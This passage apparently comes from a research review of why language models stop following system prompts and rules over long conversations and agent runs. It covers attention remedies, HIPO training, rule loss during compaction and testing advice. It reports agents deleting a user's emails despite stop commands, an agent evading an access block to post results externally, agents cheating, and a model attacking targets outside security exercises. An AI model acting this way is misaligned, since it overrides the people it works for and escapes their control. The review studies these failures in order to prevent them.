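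Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives in LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of predictions. All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it further, so the researchers compared adherence at equal losses on MMLU. Split-softmax did as well as the alternatives or better, although the test used only five system prompts, in twenty pairings.

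The timing gives less support to the idea that fading attention causes drift. Split-softmax did best early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt did best later, when there was more fading to correct. Under the split-softmax formula, the boosted share of attention keeps falling, while a repeated prompt keeps reappearing near the end of the context, which may explain this. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but lost much of its effect afterwards.

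A later paper, *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from split-softmax in five newer open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When the system prompt and the user's request conflicted, split-softmax changed adherence to the system prompt by between −0.06 and +0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each test had only one system prompt and one user message, so the results don't show whether split-softmax helps when attention to the system prompt fades over a long conversation. In the heads examined in one of these models, the system prompt already had 82% of the attention, and split-softmax with *k* = 0.5 would raise that to only 91%.

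*DIAL* (2026) adjusts the model's internal vectors at every token so that its replies express a chosen concept, without needing attention to the prompt. An instruction in the first message had almost no effect by turn 10. The overall score at that turn was 0.75 with the adjustment, compared with 0.25 with the instruction. But the adjustment's score for expressing the concept still fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. Its strength was constant throughout, so fading access to an instruction can't explain that decline. The accumulating conversation may have pulled the model away from the concept, or the method may have worked less well in long contexts because it was trained only on single replies. Training on longer contexts reduced the decline.

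### Correcting for position

Two methods from 2024 tried to fix the lost-in-the-middle problem by changing how position affects attention. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) treated the attention a document receives as the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends on its position. They measured the bias by putting the same dummy document in each position, then subtracted that bias.

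With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, the original attention weights ranked the right document among the top three in 21% of cases, barely better than the 15% expected by chance. The corrected weights did so in 68%. The model's attention therefore contained information about relevance, but the effect of position hid it. When Hsieh and colleagues redistributed attention accordingly in two 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy for answers in the middle rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. This required an additional run of the model for each document position.

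Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, looked for the source of the bias inside the model and found entries in the residual stream whose values rise or fall steadily with a token's position, mainly because of the causal mask. To reduce the bias, they multiply one of these entries by a factor such as 0.5 or −1 when computing the last token's attention in the middle layers.

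Average accuracy at finding values in a list rose from 82.3% to 97.5% in Gemma 7B but fell from 71.0% to 53.9% in LLaMA-2-13B, where the loss was largest when the value was at the beginning of the list. This fits the idea that the entry helps the model favour early tokens, so weakening it removes a useful bias along with a harmful one.

Yu and colleagues also tested the role of the causal mask more directly. In layers 2 to 8 of Mistral 7B, they prevented the tokens of the wanted list item from attending to anything before the item, as if it came first. Layers 15 to 20 then gave the item more attention wherever it was, and an item in the middle received almost as much as one at the beginning. This supports the theories that trace primacy to the causal mask. But the change also kept the content of other items out of the wanted item's vectors, which might have made the wanted item easier to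 find.

Current models have little need of either remedy for finding facts. Yu and colleagues noted that Qwen2.5 was already nearly perfect at such tasks. Neither team tested whether its method helps a model keep following a system prompt.

### Training a model to put the system prompt first

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which instructions take priority when they conflict. The system prompt usually ranks above the user's messages. Chen and colleagues, citing Wallace and colleagues (2024), say the usual method is to fine-tune a model on example replies that respect this ranking. They argue that imitating good examples doesn't teach the model what to do when it can't fully satisfy both instructions.

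HIPO instead makes adherence to the system prompt a constraint in reinforcement learning. For each reply, another language model gives one score for following the system prompt and a separate one for helping the user. Training maximises the average helpfulness score, subject to an average adherence of at least 0.7. A weight λ sets how much adherence counts, and after each step it changes to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_t - \eta\,(\bar r_{\text{sys}} - 0.7)\bigr)$$

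Here $\bar r_{\text{sys}}$ is the average adherence of the latest replies and η sets the step size. If adherence averages 0.6, λ rises. Once adherence exceeds 0.7, λ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B when the two instructions conflicted.

| Training | Adherence to the system prompt | Helpfulness to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.61 | 0.35 |
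| Imitation of good replies | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Adherence only | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.56 |

In Qwen3-8B, HIPO raised adherence in such conflicts from 0.60 to 0.70 and helpfulness from 0.27 to 0.72. It barely reduced general knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on a version of MMLU fell from 59.5% to 59.2%. However, the constraint applies to average adherence, so individual replies can still ignore the system prompt.

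Chen and colleagues attribute these gains to a shift in attention, though they concede that attention weights don't prove a cause. In Qwen3-1.7B, the system prompt's share of attention just before the reply rose from 82.2% to 82.7%, while adherence in conflicts rose from 0.56 to 0.70. An increase of half a percentage point in attention seems too small to explain that gain, although the average could hide larger changes in a few heads. Training may instead have changed what the model does with an instruction it was already attending to.

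These results support the idea that competing requests make models break their instructions. They are weaker evidence about drift, because the tests included no long conversations. The tests also covered only small open models, so the results don't show how well the main laboratories' own hierarchy training works.

### Shortening or restarting the conversation

Clearing old text can remove misleading replies and reduce dilution, but it can also delete the instruction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of a shorter context from the effect of a missing rule. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full context or a summary that kept the rules, but they did in 87% of cases when the summary left the rules out. Shortening the context therefore did no harm as long as the rules were kept. The test couldn't show whether shortening helps, because agents with the full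 context had no violations to reduce.

*Governance Decay* (2026) also attributes the loss of rules to deletion during compaction. It contrasts this with work by Gamage (2026), who found that prohibitions weaken as a conversation grows and attributed this to dilution. Deletion and dilution can both happen in one session.

Summaries vary greatly in how often they lose rules. Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints in 44 real coding sessions. Rules about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build, which an agent can often recover from its files. Wang and colleagues added rules to contexts that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long, and the methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. In one set of agent sessions, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the context grew, so summarising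 earlier may help.

Asking the summariser to look for such rules helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues then used a separate program to extract the rules and add them to every summary. This kept over 90% of the rules, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. The program prevents deletion, but it also places the rules in a short context close to the next request, so the high compliance doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

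Removing old replies can also do harm, as the lower coding scores in the "Acknowledged." test showed.

### Comparisons at equal cost

None of these studies compares different kinds of remedy with both tokens and computation held equal. Li and colleagues equalised the loss on MMLU, but repeating the prompt takes up context and classifier-free guidance runs the model twice. Robinette and colleagues estimated that repeating an instruction took 30 tokens, or 50 with an explanation of the mistake, but they didn't equalise the two. Leins and colleagues gave the same number of short and full reminders on the fixed schedule, but the full ones were about eight times as long. They didn't measure how much computation monitoring used.

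Xiang's small comparison of a growing boost with a constant one comes closest, but those are two versions of one remedy.

| Remedy | Explanation tested | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction | Weak access or emphasis | Compliance rose from 32% to 76% in Gemma 2 27B; persona drift slowed by 35–38% | Extra tokens |
| Point to the system prompt | The model has the instruction but doesn't apply it | Persona drift slowed by 22–27% | About 20 words each time |
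| Rewrite faulty replies | Copying | Compliance rose from 32% to 40% in Gemma 2 27B | Extra model calls |
| Fix the instruction's share of attention | Dilution | Compliance rose to 81% in Gemma 2 27B but fell to 39% in Gemma 7B | Access to the model's internals; some failed answers |
| Split-softmax | Fading attention | Helped LLaMA2-chat-70B; almost no effect on short prompts in newer models | Access to the model's internals; lower MMLU score |
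| Correct for position | Position bias | Gains of up to about 15 points in older models, with some losses | Extra runs or a search for the right entry |
| HIPO | Competing requests | Adherence rose from 0.60 to 0.70 in Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning with a second model as judge |
| Keep rules through compaction | Deletion | Agents exceeded their authority in 0% of cases instead of 87% | A reliable way to extract and store the rules |

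## What follows for keeping models aligned over long contexts?

Developers control a model's behaviour partly through text in its context and partly through training. A shop might write in its support chatbot's system prompt that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval, and the chatbot has no other source for this limit. But it will usually refuse to give instructions for self-harm even with an empty system prompt, because its developer trained it to refuse.

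Dilution can directly weaken the refund rule, whose share of attention can shrink as the conversation grows. The trained refusal has no tokens to dilute because it comes from the model's weights, which stay the same however long the conversation gets.

Training and system prompts overlap as sources of behaviour. Models learn to follow system prompts in training, and Chen and colleagues improved that ability with further training. Developers also use system prompts to cover gaps in training. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of its chat website, claude.ai, while it worked on a fix in training. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in that prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations.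 The safety of these models therefore depends partly on text in the context.

### Losing the text of a rule

*Governance Decay* shows how much can depend on such text. Five of its nine tasks involved rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The other four involved rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context. After compaction, they broke the organisation-specific rules in 50% of runs and the other rules in 6%.

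Trained behaviour can therefore survive the loss of a written rule, but the contexts were too short to show that it survives a long conversation. In one follow-up test, the uncompressed context had only 5,900 tokens.

Training can also make a model less dependent on written rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which agents did office tasks with many opportunities for mistakes, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The table shows how often something unintended happened.

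| Model | Any unintended outcome, without the policy | With the policy | Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Losing the policy halfway through a task would probably matter much more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI didn't test that. GPT-6 Astra still needs some limits written into its instructions. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

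### Trained safety behaviour in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement included no figures and didn't identify a cause.

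A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so only the effect of the training can weaken. One possible reason it weakens is that a model sees few very long conversations in training. Another is that trained behaviour depends on cues in the text. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts early on and asks an ambiguous question 200 messages later, the model needs the earlier message to recognise the risk, and attention to that message can fade just as attention to a rule can. The conversation may also draw the model away from its usual assistant character, as Lu and colleagues found in simulated chats.

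In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly by giving agents harmful tasks and adding up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the abstract but by half according to the results section. Longer contexts therefore don't always make models refuse less.

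Models that refused less often didn't necessarily complete more harmful tasks either. With 200,000 added tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Random text is a poor substitute for a long personal conversation, so the experiment doesn't test the problem that OpenAI described.

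### Changes to ChatGPT and newer tests

By October 2025, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model and begun redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new test of long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on this test.

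A later update dealt with risks that become clear only over many messages. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements.

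The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. Like a repeated instruction, a note gives the model the important information again. But the notes can be wrong. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users who react to what the model writes. This test scores every reply, while OpenAI's standard tests score only the final one. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. However, the score is the overall share of safe replies, so it doesn't show whether the unsafe ones came early or late in a conversation.

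### Agents that work for hours

Users often give an agent its limits once, at the start. Web pages, files and test results then fill the context, which dilutes the limits and eventually triggers compaction. Salle and colleagues found that GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest compaction threshold they tested.

On the programming benchmark, the average number of rules missing from the summary rose from 0.9 out of three after the first compaction to 1.9 after the tenth and 2.4 after the fifteenth. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule that is dropped doesn't come back. Part of the rise may be due to which models were still running at later compactions, because the GPT models compacted often and also lost more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.7 of the three rules on average, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents began cheating before the first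 compaction, so the lost rules didn't cause them to start.

Long runs can also weaken adherence to instructions that are still in the context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one run of an agent). Training one model to remember instructions better kept it aligned for longer. The report gives no figures, and the improvement is compatible with several explanations of drift.

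An OpenClaw agent's deletion of Summer Yue's emails shows why it matters whether an instruction was removed or ignored. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent ignored Yue's commands. By Yue's own account, compaction had removed the original instruction to wait for approval. But Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue also told the agent three times within three minutes to stop, while it kept issuing commands.

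Those messages were new, so neither their distance from the reply nor the earlier compaction can explain why they failed. The model may have disregarded them, or the software may not have delivered them until the model finished its current work. Checking the model's exact input at each step would show which happened.

The other incident happened at OpenAI, where an agent was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The agent spent an hour getting around a block on external access, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI describes the two instructions as conflicting and doesn't mention the loss of either, so the cause looks like the conflict rather than deletion.

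### Has a drifting model changed its goals?

A model can stop following its prompt without acquiring new goals. If the French chatbot slips into English, its weights haven't changed, and it will normally start the next conversation in French. In the *SEQUOR* benchmark, models also recovered when they received a new instruction late in a conversation, which would be surprising if they had lost the goal of following instructions.

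In *Governance Decay*, the user had asked for the forbidden action, so an agent that emailed an outsider after compaction was following that request when it no longer had the rule against it. This kind of failure can be as harmful as one caused by a change in the model's goals. To show that the goals had changed, researchers would need to find the model pursuing the same outcome in different contexts, even after someone restated the instruction.

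Good adherence is also limited evidence about a model's goals. A model can follow a rule only because the rule is in its context, and break it once the rule is removed.

### Testing and deployment

Developers should test models at the lengths and numbers of turns they expect in use. Yue's instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction. In McMillan's coding sessions, the agent typically first left out the required comment at the fourth function, so a test with one function would usually have missed the problem.

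Testers can get realistic context lengths by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 internal coding tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write that turn instead. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the earlier turns came from a mix of models, so testers also need full runs, in which a model's own mistakes can build up over the conversation.

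Even without drift, GPT-6 Astra's rate of 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks would give a 47% chance of at least one over 1,000 tasks. To detect drift, testers therefore need to compare failure rates early and late in a run, not just count failures.

Evaluations should also measure adherence and recall separately, because models often break rules they can still restate. If a rule is missing from the model's input, it needs to be kept there. If the rule is present but the model can't restate it, the model is probably failing to retrieve it. If the model restates the rule and still breaks it, possible causes include competing requests, mistakes copied from earlier in the context, and weak attention to the rule during the task.

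A task score can't replace either measure. Salle and colleagues found that the compaction threshold barely affected scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though compaction removed rules.

Critical limits should be restated close to the action they govern. In two-option test questions, Wang and colleagues found that models made the permitted choice about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, and 94% to 98% of the time when the rule came right after the summary. The improvement reflects both keeping the rule and placing it nearby. Emphasising a rule helps less. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised the share of rules that one summariser kept from 9% to 22%.

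Rules are safer where compaction can't remove them. In a test of three models, *Governance Decay* found that compaction raised violations of an organisation's rules by 50 percentage points when the rules came from a user's message, but didn't raise them when the rules were in a system message that the software preserved. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, now keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next. It can also search earlier windows for missing requirements, but it must first recognise that it needs to.

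Software should enforce any limit that must never fail, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model's attention. It can require the user to confirm each deletion, or give an agent access to an inbox without permission to delete anything. These controls work the same way however long the conversation gets. For coding rules, McMillan points out that violations may go unnoticed without automated checks.

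External limits can fail too, as the Slack incident showed. After that and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole of a run and can pause the run. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

Users also need a way to stop an agent without relying on the model to read a message. Yue couldn't stop the deletions by phone and had to run to the computer. A stop button that cuts off the agent's access to its tools would work even if the model didn't follow any instructions.
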